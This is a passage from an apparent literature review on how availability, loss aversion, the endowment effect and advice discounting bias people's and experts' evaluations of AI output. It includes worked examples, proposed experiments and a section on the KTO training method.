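People also judge an AI by which tasks it fails. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. Someone who believes this will learn more from a failure on an easy task than from one on a hard task. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one fails 2% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and a weak one fails 20% and 80%. After a failure on an easy task, the chance that the AI is weak rises from 50% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) = 91%. After a failure on a hard task, it rises only to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.50) = 62%.

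The reasoning is sound if problems that are hard for people are also hard for AI. The 2023 version of ChatGPT that Dreyfuss and Raux tested solved 82% of 414 school mathematics problems, and did about as well on those that people found hard as on those they found easy. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder ones. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem, and raised them more after it solved a hard one.

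Availability can't explain the first of these results, because participants made their initial predictions before they saw any of ChatGPT's answers in the experiment. The other two could reflect memory, since a failure on an easy problem is striking, but participants updated their predictions right after seeing one result, so they had hardly any time to forget it.

Availability is a more plausible explanation for the results of a field experiment with a parenting chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux showed two groups, about 900 parents and expectant parents in total, real exchanges in which the chatbot had misunderstood the question. Other parents had rated the two groups' answers as equally useless, but one group's answers were further from anything a person might have said. When a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is a more understandable mistake than advice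 on baby food. Afterwards, 39% of the group with the stranger answers asked for a link to the chatbot instead of to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group.

The odder answers may have been more memorable, or they may have seemed to reveal a worse system. Dreyfuss and Raux favour the second explanation, but they did not test what participants remembered. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants also rated the AI harshly for mistakes that people would seldom make. Their ratings averaged about 95 when it found everyone in the images and about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible. Humans spot a partly hidden person fairly easily, so the participants may have expected the AI to do so too.

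Anthis and colleagues tested the same idea with their diagrams and found less support for it. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. However, errors on easy diagrams reduced participants' general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones did.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a wider range of 79 tasks. They collected 19,000 examples of how people predict a model's success elsewhere after seeing it get something right or wrong. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities often did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to use them for, because people trusted them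 in the wrong places.

This evidence is about what people conclude from an example they already have in mind, whereas availability is about which examples come to mind. The two errors could add up. A lawyer who mainly remembers an AI system's failures on contracts might overestimate how often it fails there, and then wrongly expect it to fail on tax questions too.

### An experiment that would isolate recall

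To isolate availability, researchers would have to change what experts remember without changing what they know about the system. Suppose each expert in a group reviews the same 200 outputs, 8 of them faulty. A week later, each expert rereads four of the failures or four of the successes, depending on a coin toss. The experts know about the coin toss, so the rereading tells them nothing new about the system. They then estimate the system's failure rate and list the outputs they remember.

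If availability matters, the experts who reread failures should give higher estimates and list more failures. The gap should disappear among experts who first see a written tally of 8 failures in 200, because they don't need to rely on memory. If the estimates within each group had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the researchers would need about 63 experts per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

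A variation could test whether ease of recall affects experts' estimates of the failure rate, apart from the number of examples recalled. Half the experts would try to list two failures and the other half all eight. Those who try to list eight would probably recall more failures but find the task harder. If ease drives the estimate, they should give the lower failure rate. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues used this method in 1991 to study how people judge their own assertiveness.

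The experts could then review new outputs with planted faults to test whether a distorted estimate also affects their verdicts. An expert who thinks failures are common should reject outputs on weaker evidence, so the criterion (c) would fall while sensitivity (d′) stayed the same.

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment of this kind on experts who judge AI output. The studies of doctors make it plausible that availability affects these experts too, but nobody has measured how much.

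## Loss aversion: when an error counts for more than an improvement

An expert can remember every output correctly and still judge an AI system too harshly by giving its errors too much weight. A loss-averse reviewer marks a system down more for a new error than they mark it up for an equally important improvement. Researchers have mostly studied loss aversion with money, and there is very little direct evidence on people judging AI output.

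### The value function

Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below some starting level, called the reference point, rather than by the total they end up with. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the idea. If x is the distance from the reference point, its value is

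v(x) = x^α for a gain

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α for a loss.

They estimated both parameters for each of 25 graduate students who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median λ was 2.25 and the median α was 0.88. With these values, a gain of $100 is worth 57.5 and a loss of $100 is worth −129.5.

The exponent α produces diminishing sensitivity. A change in a gain or a loss matters less the further it is from the reference point. The first $10 of a gain adds 7.6 to its value, but raising the gain from $100 to $110 adds only 5.0.

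The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was winning at least $202. Students' answers to another pair of questions depended heavily on the reference point. When the worse result of a coin toss changed from losing $20 to losing $50, students wanted the better result to rise from $50 to $112, an extra $62 to make up for $30. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to all the fixed amounts, so that no result was a loss, and students asked for only $29 to make up for the same $30.

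### Three improvements and two errors

Suppose an AI system revises an expert's report and makes three improvements and two errors, all equally important. A reviewer who weighs them equally gets 3 − 2 = +1 and accepts the revision. A reviewer who counts losses double gets 3 − 2 × 2 = −1 and rejects it, even though it improved the report. Reviewers will reject this revision whenever they weigh losses more than 1.5 times as heavily as gains.

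This only happens if the reviewer weighs the improvements and errors separately and has to accept or reject the revision as a whole. A reviewer who first cancels the two errors against two of the improvements is left with one improvement and no loss, and accepts the revision whatever their λ. If the software lets reviewers accept changes one at a time, they can keep the improvements and reject the errors.

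### When an error really does cost more

Strict reviewers aren't necessarily loss-averse, because errors often do more harm than improvements do good. Suppose that accepting a faulty output costs 9, and that rejecting a sound one costs 1, for the time it takes to redo the work. If the chance of a fault is p, accepting costs 9p on average and rejecting costs 1 − p. Rejecting is cheaper when

9p > 1 − p, or p > 1/10.

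In general, if c_f is the cost of accepting a faulty output and c_s is the cost of rejecting a sound one, the reviewer should reject when p is above

p* = c_s / (c_s + c_f).

If 100 outputs each have a 15% chance of being faulty, and accepting them all would lead to an average loss of 135 while rejecting them all would lead to a loss of 85, then rejecting them is the right decision. It may look like loss aversion because the reviewer throws away about 85 sound outputs to avoid 15 faulty ones.

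Loss aversion is any extra weight a reviewer gives to an error beyond its real cost. If accepting a faulty output costs 9 and rejecting a good one costs 1, the reviewer should reject an output only when its chance of being faulty is above 10%. If the reviewer counts the cost of an accepted fault double, as 18, this threshold falls to 1/19, or about 5%. The reviewer would then reject 100 outputs that each have a 7% chance of being faulty, at an average total cost of 93, when accepting them would have cost 63.

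A low criterion (c) is therefore poor evidence of loss aversion unless the researcher knows how harmful each kind of mistake is. The threshold also moves only if the reviewer doubles the weight of just one kind of mistake. A reviewer who feels both mistakes as losses doubles both weights and still rejects at 10%. Which mistake feels like a loss depends on the reference point.

### Four possible reference points

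Prospect theory has no rule for finding the reference point, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that no formal theory of this step existed. A reviewer could compare an AI answer with a human draft, the previous model's answer, or a perfect answer. The AI's own answer or recommendation could also become the reference point.

Suppose the AI answer deserves 7 out of 10 for accuracy and 9 for clarity. The table shows how a reviewer who counts losses double would value it against three reference points.

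| Reference point | Its accuracy and clarity | Change in accuracy | Change in clarity | Value of the AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human draft | 9 and 6 | −2 | +3 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Previous model's answer | 6 and 7 | +1 | +2 | 1 + 2 = +3 |
| Perfect answer | 10 and 10 | −3 | −1 | −6 − 2 = −8 |

The reviewer accepts the AI answer as a replacement for the previous model's answer but not for the human draft. Without loss aversion, the AI answer would beat the draft 16 points to 15.

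Now suppose the AI answer is already in the document and the reviewer considers going back to the human draft. That would gain 2 points of accuracy and lose 3 of clarity, for a value of 2 − 6 = −4, so the reviewer keeps the AI answer. The same person would keep whichever text came first. (The endowment effect would push in the same direction.)

When the reference point is a perfect answer, every shortcoming is a loss, so λ multiplies them all equally and can't change which answer ranks higher. The AI answer scores −8 and the human draft −10, so the AI answer ranks higher, as it does without loss aversion. This suggests that loss aversion is less likely to distort a comparison when graders deduct points from full marks, or award points from zero, than when they look for what got better and what got worse.

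Diminishing sensitivity can still distort the comparison. Dietvorst and Bharti argued in 2020 that this is why people reject algorithms in fields where outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose an algorithm's forecasts always miss by 10, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 21 the other half. The person's average miss is larger, at 10.5. But if a miss feels as large as its actual size raised to the power of 0.88, the algorithm's misses feel like 7.6 and the person's feel like 7.3 on average, so someone who compares forecasts with perfection may prefer the person.

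Nobody seems to have measured which reference point expert reviewers use. An experimenter could show three groups the same AI answer, beside a better text for the first group, a worse one for the second and an equally good one for the third. With a simple contrast effect, the first group's ratings would fall about as far below the third group's as the second group's rose above them. With loss aversion, the drop should be about twice the rise.

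### When the AI's recommendation is the reference point

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models people who measure their decisions against an algorithm's recommendation. A recommendation normally influences decisions by changing beliefs. For example, a reviewer who learns that an AI checker would reject an answer has reason to think the answer is more likely to be faulty. In the model, the recommendation also changes preferences, because a mistake feels worse to someone who went against the advice.

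Their examples are judges deciding on bail and doctors deciding whether to order a test, but the model also fits a reviewer with an AI checker. For example, the reviewer could face the same costs of 9 and 1 as before and count losses double.

If the checker recommends accepting, following it brings no gain or loss. Rejecting a faulty output avoids a loss of 9, which is a gain, while rejecting a sound one loses 1, which counts as 2. The reviewer therefore rejects only when 9p > 2(1 − p). If the checker recommends rejecting, accepting a sound output gains 1, while accepting a faulty one loses 9, which counts as 18. The reviewer then accepts only when 1 − p is at least 18p.

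| Checker's recommendation | The reviewer rejects when the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Accept | 18% |
| Reject | 5% |

Loss aversion therefore makes this reviewer more lenient after one recommendation and stricter after the other. In both cases the reviewer follows the checker too often and relies too little on their own knowledge.

The chance of a fault in the table already includes whatever the reviewer learned from the checker, so this effect differs from anchoring, which would change the reviewer's estimate of that chance. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could ask reviewers for both the probability of a fault and a verdict. If two groups give the same probability but different verdicts, the recommendation has changed something other than their beliefs.

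Loss aversion may do little harm. In McLaughlin and Spiess's simplest example, the person and the algorithm each see a separate random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad when the two numbers add up to at least 1. If the two kinds of error cost 9 and 1, a person who decides alone has an average cost of 0.45 per decision. A recommendation based on whether the algorithm's number is above one half cuts this to 0.225 if the person isn't loss-averse, and to 0.236 if the person counts losses double. Loss aversion adds little to the average cost here because it changes only close calls, in which both choices cost about the same. But McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings people can do worse with any recommendation than with none.

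McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the algorithm should sometimes answer "don't know". If that answer creates no reference point, reviewers can use their own knowledge in those cases. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a designer with this third option can always find a policy that does at least as well, on average, as the person alone or the algorithm alone.

This is all theoretical, since they ran no experiment, and loss aversion is only one of their two reasons for expecting the effect. The other is fear of blame. A doctor who departs from a recommendation and harms a patient may have more trouble defending the decision in court. A manager who turns down a good applicant rarely faces any consequences, because nobody sees how well that person would have worked. The person deciding has a real reason to avoid blame, even when the resulting caution is bad for patients or employers. Either motive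 would lead to the same decisions, so a reviewer's reluctance to overrule an AI isn't enough to show loss aversion.

McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments in which people followed a recommendation more closely when they saw it before making their own judgment. This result fits their model, but anchoring would explain it equally well.

### Choosing between a human and an AI

Two recent projects tested whether the threat of losing money makes people more or less willing to rely on AI, and got opposite results.

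In *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* (2025), Bockstedt and Buckman let participants delegate a decision task to a human or an AI assistant. When participants earned money for good performance, they strongly preferred the human, even if the AI had already done better on the task. When they started with money and lost some of it for poor performance, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. The result held across different levels of task complexity and payment sizes. Bockstedt and Buckman think the threat of a loss made participants more aware of their situation, which would mean that the threat improved their judgment rather than biasing it.

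*Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with 200 students at Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Everyone first did a tedious coding task for pay. Half received €5 in cash and then faced an investment decision in which they could lose €3. The other half received €2 and could gain €3, so everyone would leave with either €2 or €5. Participants chose whether an algorithm or a human expert would make the decision for them. The chance of ending up with €2 was 30% with the algorithm and 40% with the expert.

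Choosing the human expert gave a lower expected payment in both groups, €3.80 compared with €4.10 for the algorithm. Yet 23 of the 100 students who faced a loss chose the expert, compared with 9 of the 100 who could make a gain (p = 0.007). The difference of 14 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 24, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

Loss aversion alone would have produced the opposite result. The algorithm lowers the chance of the bad outcome by 10 points. To a student who counts losses double, that reduction is worth €0.60 (0.1 × €6) when the bad outcome is losing €3, and €0.30 (0.1 × €3) when it is missing a €3 gain. Students who faced a loss should therefore have been more inclined to use the algorithm, as Bizer and colleagues had expected. They suggest that people turn to humans when the consequences of a decision seem more serious.

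The two projects may disagree because their participants started with different levels of distrust. When they could earn money, Bockstedt and Buckman's participants strongly preferred the human, so there was a strong preference that the threat of a loss could remove. Only 9% of the Ostfalia students chose the human in that situation. Another possible reason is that the Ostfalia students knew the exact odds. Bizer and colleagues cite a third experiment, by Lin and colleagues (2023), where trust in a human's advice depended on whether people faced a gain or a loss, but trust in a computer's advice did not.

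None of this shows how loss aversion affects ratings of AI output. Both projects measured willingness to use a system, and someone can think an answer is good without wanting to stake money on it. The participants also risked their own money, whereas a reviewer who accepts a faulty answer usually loses nothing directly.

### How large is loss aversion?

The figure of 2.25 comes from only 25 students, but two meta-analyses cited by Bizer and colleagues give similar averages. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) found that losses had about twice the impact of gains, though this varied considerably between settings. Brown and colleagues (2021) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and reported a mean between 1.8 and 2.1. With any of these averages, the revision with three improvements and two errors would be rejected. The averages may be too high, though, if researchers were more likely to publish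 results that showed loss aversion.

Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, have more impact than gains. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, called that conclusion overstated but thought the wider argument worthwhile.

One of the critics' alternative explanations is that people prefer to leave things as they are. Someone who rejects an AI's revision may prefer not to change the text. The reviewer who kept whichever text came first could be acting on this preference without being loss-averse.

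A large replication strongly supports other parts of prospect theory but provides little evidence about the size of λ. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues put the choices from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results matched the original for 94% of the questions, although some effects were weaker. Ruggeri and colleagues list six effects that those questions test, such as people's preference for certain outcomes and the excessive weight they give to small probabilities, but loss aversion isn't on the list.

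Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's press release *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion* mislabeled risk aversion as loss aversion. It defined loss aversion as preferring small guaranteed outcomes to larger risky ones, a preference people can have even when every possible outcome is a gain.

The most useful evidence on expertise comes from *Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues, 2020), which studied five samples totalling 17,720 people. In one task, 360 European car buyers could accept or refuse coin tosses that could win them €6 or lose them between €2 and €7. Mrkva and colleagues calculated loss aversion, λ, by dividing 6 by the smallest loss a person refused, so someone who accepted a loss of €2 but refused €3 had a λ of 2.

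Across the samples, people with more knowledge and experience of a subject were less loss-averse, but people at every level showed some loss aversion. The effect of knowledge was also narrow, since buyers who knew more about fuel economy were less loss-averse about it but not about comfort. Mrkva and colleagues argue that a preference for leaving things alone doesn't easily explain these differences, because experience should make people more attached to what they are used to.

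A specialist might therefore be less loss-averse about AI answers in their own field than in a neighbouring one. But these are correlations from surveys of consumers, and earlier evidence on professionals is mixed. Mrkva and colleagues cite studies in which experienced sports card dealers were less loss-averse than newcomers, while experienced stock and option traders were more loss-averse. Professional golfers, including Tiger Woods, also showed loss aversion when putting.

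### A training method built on prospect theory

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a way of training language models named after the two psychologists who developed prospect theory. They trained models on outputs labeled only as desirable or undesirable. Many developers at the time used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs pairs of outputs and a record of which one people preferred.

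For each output, let r be the logarithm of how many times likelier the model in training is to produce it than the original model was. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the average r over the new model's outputs. Training then tries to raise the value

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable output

v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable output,

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). This S-shaped curve levels off far from the reference point, which gives the method its diminishing sensitivity, and β controls how quickly it does so. A λ_U larger than λ_D would correspond to loss aversion.

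KTO matched or beat DPO in most of the comparisons. In one, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% for the same model trained with DPO. By default, λ_D and λ_U are both 1, so gains and losses count equally, which suggests that loss aversion in the people who label outputs does not explain why the method works. Ethayarajh and colleagues also varied λ_D while keeping λ_U at 1, and the table includes their results on GSM8K and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

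| Weight on desirable outputs (λ_D) | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| 0.75 | 52.0% | 50.6% |
| 1.00 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 1.33 | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| 2.00 | 43.0% | 45.3% |

In the top row, undesirable outputs count twice as much as desirable ones, which is close to the usual estimate of human loss aversion, and the BBH score is the lowest of the five. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable outputs between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of undesirable ones, after adjusting for how many outputs carry each label.

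Other parts of prospect theory did help. Removing the reference point lowered the scores by about 4 points, and replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut the BBH score to 6.1%. But these results concern how a model learns, and Ethayarajh and colleagues did not measure loss aversion in the people who gave the feedback. One of their explanations for KTO's success is that the curve gives little influence to examples with an extreme r, which are often mislabelled.

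Developers mostly use the two weights to correct for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable outputs. When Ethayarajh and colleagues threw away 90% of the desirable outputs, they raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. *SLIME* (2026) describes the weights as a way to handle such imbalances, and *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on KTO to make models more factual, also says the method handles them well. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving undesirable outputs more weight for tasks like preventing toxic text, where avoiding bad outputs matters most. Developers would have the same reason to do this even if no rater were loss-averse.

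## The endowment effect and attachment to one's own judgment

Loss aversion may also explain the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more because they own it. An expert who has written an answer might therefore demand too much of an AI answer before accepting it as a replacement. Experts often give AI advice less weight than it deserves, but there is little evidence that ownership is the reason.

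### Mugs, money and chocolate

The standard demonstration comes from Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. They gave coffee mugs, which sold for $6 at the campus bookstore, to half of a class of 44 students at Cornell University. The owners then marked the prices at which they would sell, and the other students the prices at which they would buy. Since the seating order decided who got a mug, both groups should have valued the mugs about equally, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. Only one to four mugs were traded in each of four rounds. The median owner wanted $5.25, and the median buyer offered $2.25 to $2.75.

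The same students had just traded tokens with fixed cash values under the same rules. They made 33 trades over three rounds, exactly the number economic theory predicts, so the rules probably did not confuse them.

In another experiment, Kahneman and colleagues added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and decided at each price whether to receive a mug or the money. Sellers and choosers would both leave with either a mug or cash, but the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. Buyers, who had to spend their own money, offered $2.87, so the gap between sellers and buyers came mostly from sellers' reluctance to give up the mug.

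Loss aversion may explain the difference, because sellers count giving up the mug as a loss, while choosers count receiving it as a gain. If losses weigh about twice as much as gains, sellers should ask for about twice as much as choosers. Here they asked for 2.3 times as much.

The effect also appears without prices. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which one class received mugs and could swap them for Swiss chocolate, while another received the chocolate and could swap it for mugs. Of the students who started with a mug, 89% ended up with one, compared with 10% of those who started with chocolate. In a third class, which chose between the two, 56% took the mug. This experiment is the closest parallel to a reviewer who can keep one text or replace it with another.

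Plott and Zeiler, in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, objected that the price gap might arise because participants misunderstand how the experiment elicits their valuations. In a 2011 reply to critics, they wrote that procedures designed to prevent such misconceptions can make the gap appear or disappear. Later evidence is mixed. A reassessment of their experiment confirmed that the gap disappears for mugs under their procedures, but found that it persists for lotteries. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to replicate Plott and Zeiler's result. A large price gap is therefore weaker evidence of a change in preferences than it first seemed.

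### What an expert could own

In AI evaluation, the clearest candidate for an endowment effect is a draft or first answer that the expert produced alone. An expert might also feel that an AI output is theirs because they prompted or edited it. Or they might become attached to a familiar model and mark down answers from its replacement.

Nobody has shown that the mug results carry over to these cases, and the effect may well be weaker. Kahneman and colleagues argue that owners won't be reluctant to sell something if a perfect substitute is available at a lower price. An expert can often regenerate an AI answer in seconds, but a draft that took a day is harder to replace. Loyalty to a familiar model may also be sensible, because someone who has used it for a year knows where it tends to fail.

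People also place extra value on things they helped make. This is a separate effect, since the students had done nothing to make their mugs. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named it the IKEA effect in 2012. In one of their experiments, people who had assembled a plain storage box bid an average of $0.78 for it, while others bid $0.48 for an identical ready-made box. An expert who spends an hour improving an AI report could overrate it for the same reason, even if the report belongs to someone else.

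Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel found that writing with AI lowered people's sense of ownership of the text, and that having to write longer prompts raised it again. But people can feel that a text is theirs without overrating it. An experimenter could test for overrating by having experts score passages they had edited and passages a colleague had edited, then comparing both sets of scores with those of outsiders who don't know who edited what. Even then, experts may prefer their own edits without any bias, because they edit to suit their own taste.

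Riley and colleagues found that translators kept more of their own earlier error marks than of another translator's, although nobody told them whose marks they were reviewing. Unless they recognised their own work, they kept these marks because they still agreed with them.

### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists have studied attachment to one's own opinion mostly by looking at how people use advice. Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019), in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, quote the usual finding that people move about 30% of the way towards advice, compared with the 50% that simple averaging would require. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 129 datasets and 17,296 people, found that people moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality.

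Giving too little weight to advice does more harm when the adviser is much more accurate than the person judging. If a person and an AI system both typically miss by 10 points and make unrelated errors, moving 30% of the way toward the AI's estimate gives a typical error of 7.6, barely worse than the 7.1 from moving halfway. If the AI typically misses by only 5, moving 30% gives an error of 7.2, while the best weight (80%) gives 4.5. In that case, even copying the AI's estimate, with its typical error of 5, would be better than moving 30%.

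People also respond too little to the number of advisers. Yaniv (2012) reports that they give advisers' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. If all the opinions, including the person's own, were equally accurate and independent, eight advisers should together get 8/9 of the weight, or 89%.

People's tendency to discount advice can also be explained without ownership. Yaniv describes an account in which people discount advice because they know their own thoughts but not the adviser's. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, also start from the idea that people know more that supports their own judgment than supports someone else's. A doctor who thinks a patient has pneumonia remembers the cough and the fever, but may see only a number from the AI. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that discounting may be sensible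 outside the laboratory, where trusting the wrong person can have serious consequences.

### Radiologists and fact-checkers

The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues also gave AI predictions too little weight. Seeing the prediction reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by only 18%. In the model described earlier, the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own should each get a weight of 1, but the radiologists gave the AI's evidence 0.26 and their own 0.87.

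The weight of 0.87 is evidence against an ownership effect, because a radiologist who overvalued a reading for being their own should have given it a weight above 1. Open distrust of the AI isn't an obvious explanation either, since only 16% of those who answered a closing survey thought it was inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference to the results.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a different pattern among people without specialist training. In the first part of the experiment, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements were true. Beside each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct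 answer.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time overall, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, they were right 62% of the time and so added useful information. But when the AI put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it.

Participants were also overconfident. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky fitted a model like the one used for the radiologists to a second group of participants and found weights of 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on the participants' own information. They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, correcting the underweighting of the AI would raise it by only 0.1, and using both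 sources perfectly would raise it by 2.2.

The two patterns can lead to nearly the same answer. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, a person's own evidence lowers that to 20%, and the AI's evidence is eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the right answer is 67%. The radiologists' weights give about 34% and the fact-checkers' weights about 36%. Someone who saw only the final estimates couldn't tell whether a person had trusted the AI too little or themselves too much.

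Alex Moehring, who worked on both studies, suggests in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) that radiologists have learned from long practice how much to trust their own readings. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in their tasks, AI systems and statistical methods, so comparing them can't establish that expertise corrects overconfidence.

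### Tutors who overrode correct advice

In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), experience seemed to make people less willing to follow an AI. The study compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online participants. Everyone learned the guidelines for effective praise, such as praising a student's effort rather than talent, and then judged whether tutors' remarks met them. Each person judged 20 remarks with each of five interfaces, one with no AI and four that showed a verdict from GPT-4, sometimes with an explanation. The researchers chose the remarks so that the AI was right on 16 of every 20.

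Chen and colleagues report that tutors were wrong on 19.5% of the remarks the AI had judged correctly, compared with 13.1% for the online participants. But these averages include the interface without AI, which the table shows separately from the average of the other four interfaces.

| Share of wrong answers | Tutors without AI | Tutors with AI | Online participants without AI | Online participants with AI |
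|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks the AI judged correctly | 25% | 18% | 22% | 11% |
| Remarks the AI judged incorrectly | 52% | 70% | 54% | 80% |

The AI influenced both groups, but the tutors less, whether it was right or wrong. The tutors made fewer mistakes than the online participants when the AI was wrong and more when it was right. Since the AI was usually right, their resistance made them less accurate overall. With AI, the tutors were right 72% of the time and the online participants 76%. Always following the AI would have been right 80% of the time.

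The tutors had no advantage in accuracy that would justify this caution, since without AI they were right 70% of the time and the online participants 71%. Overconfidence would fit these results, but the study didn't measure it. The "experienced" tutors were also 22 years old on average, 17 years younger than the online participants, and the researchers recruited the two groups differently, so something other than tutoring experience may explain the gap.

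### Other explanations that fit

Ownership of a first answer explains little of this, because there often was no first answer. The fact-checkers saw the AI's probability before they gave their own, and the tutors saw its verdict beside the remark. Some of the radiologists gave an unaided reading first, but the published weights combine their readings with those of others who saw the two versions in varying order. People could still feel that an opinion they formed while reading is theirs, but that feeling is hard to distinguish from believing the opinion.

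Dislike of AI is another possibility. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026, *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Readers rated the same poems and stories lower when they believed a machine had written them. The penalty remained when readers were asked to judge coherence and logic rather than art, and when they first read about how capable AI is. They rated a story just as low when they believed a person had written it with AI as a tool. The best predictor of the lower ratings was that readers found the work less authentic.

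Authenticity matters less for a diagnosis or a fact-check than for a poem. In the experiments with Greek teachers and Olympic forecasters, labeling a proposed answer as AI-generated did not clearly reduce its influence, and may have slightly increased it. People also discount advice from other people. Dislike of AI could still lower an expert's ratings of essays or design work, where the expert may care who made the work.

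### A swap experiment for AI answers

An experiment modelled on the mug-and-chocolate experiment could isolate the effect of ownership. Experts would receive a case they had never seen, along with two AI answers of equal quality. A coin toss would decide which answer went into the expert's file as "your answer", and the expert could swap it for the other before submitting. Overconfidence, private reasons and dislike of AI could not explain a preference for the assigned answer, because an AI wrote both. Without an endowment effect, about half of the experts should keep the assigned answer. If the true share were 60%, about 200 independent choices would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

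Some experts might keep the assigned answer just to avoid changing it. A second group could therefore see the same screen with a colleague's name on the file and choose for that colleague. If experts kept their own assigned answers more often than their colleagues', ownership would be the likely reason.

In a separate test, experts would write their own answers and then decide whether to replace them with different answers from an AI. The researchers would change one thing at a time for a randomly chosen half of the experts.

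| What half the experts see | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The AI answer under a colleague's name | Dislike of AI |
| Full reasons for the AI answer | Better access to one's own reasons |
| Their own past accuracy on similar cases | Overconfidence |

An explanation gains support if the change that tests it makes experts accept more of the AI answers that are better than their own. Before deciding, every expert would also state how likely each answer is to be right. Overconfidence should show up in these probabilities. If an expert gives the AI's answer a 60% chance and their own 40%, but still submits their own, the cause must be something other than their belief about which answer is right, such as ownership or fear of blame.

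### How experts can both anchor and underweight

Experts can be anchored by AI answers and still give them too little weight, because researchers judge the two errors against different standards. An expert who moves 30% of the way towards a random number has moved too far, since the number should have no influence. Moving 30% of the way is too little when the advice comes from a system whose answers should get a weight of 80%.

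The order of events may matter as well, because an expert may stay too close to whichever estimate they start from. Suppose a pathologist's own impression is 20% tumour cells and the AI's estimate is 40%. If the two are equally reliable, the best estimate is 30%. A pathologist who settles on 20% first and then moves 30% of the way towards the AI's estimate ends at 26%, which gives that estimate too little weight. One who starts from the AI's 40% and moves 30% of the way towards their own impression ends at 34%, which looks like anchoring.

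Experiments partly support this account. In Yaniv's studies of calorie estimates, people made better use of others' estimates when they had no chance to form their own opinion first. The experts in *EduPanel*, who rated videos before seeing the AI's scores, seldom moved towards a false score, whereas Schroeder's crowd workers accepted most of the themes they saw in advance. But those two studies differed in more than the order. The fact-checkers also underweighted an AI probability even though they had seen it from the start, perhaps because they formed an opinion as soon as they read the statement.

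Both errors can also occur in the same person. The radiologists responded too weakly to the AI overall, but when it estimated a 20% to 60% chance of disease, they raised their own estimates on average. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a radiologist who allowed for the overlap between the two sources would have lowered them.

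## Fatigue during long review sessions

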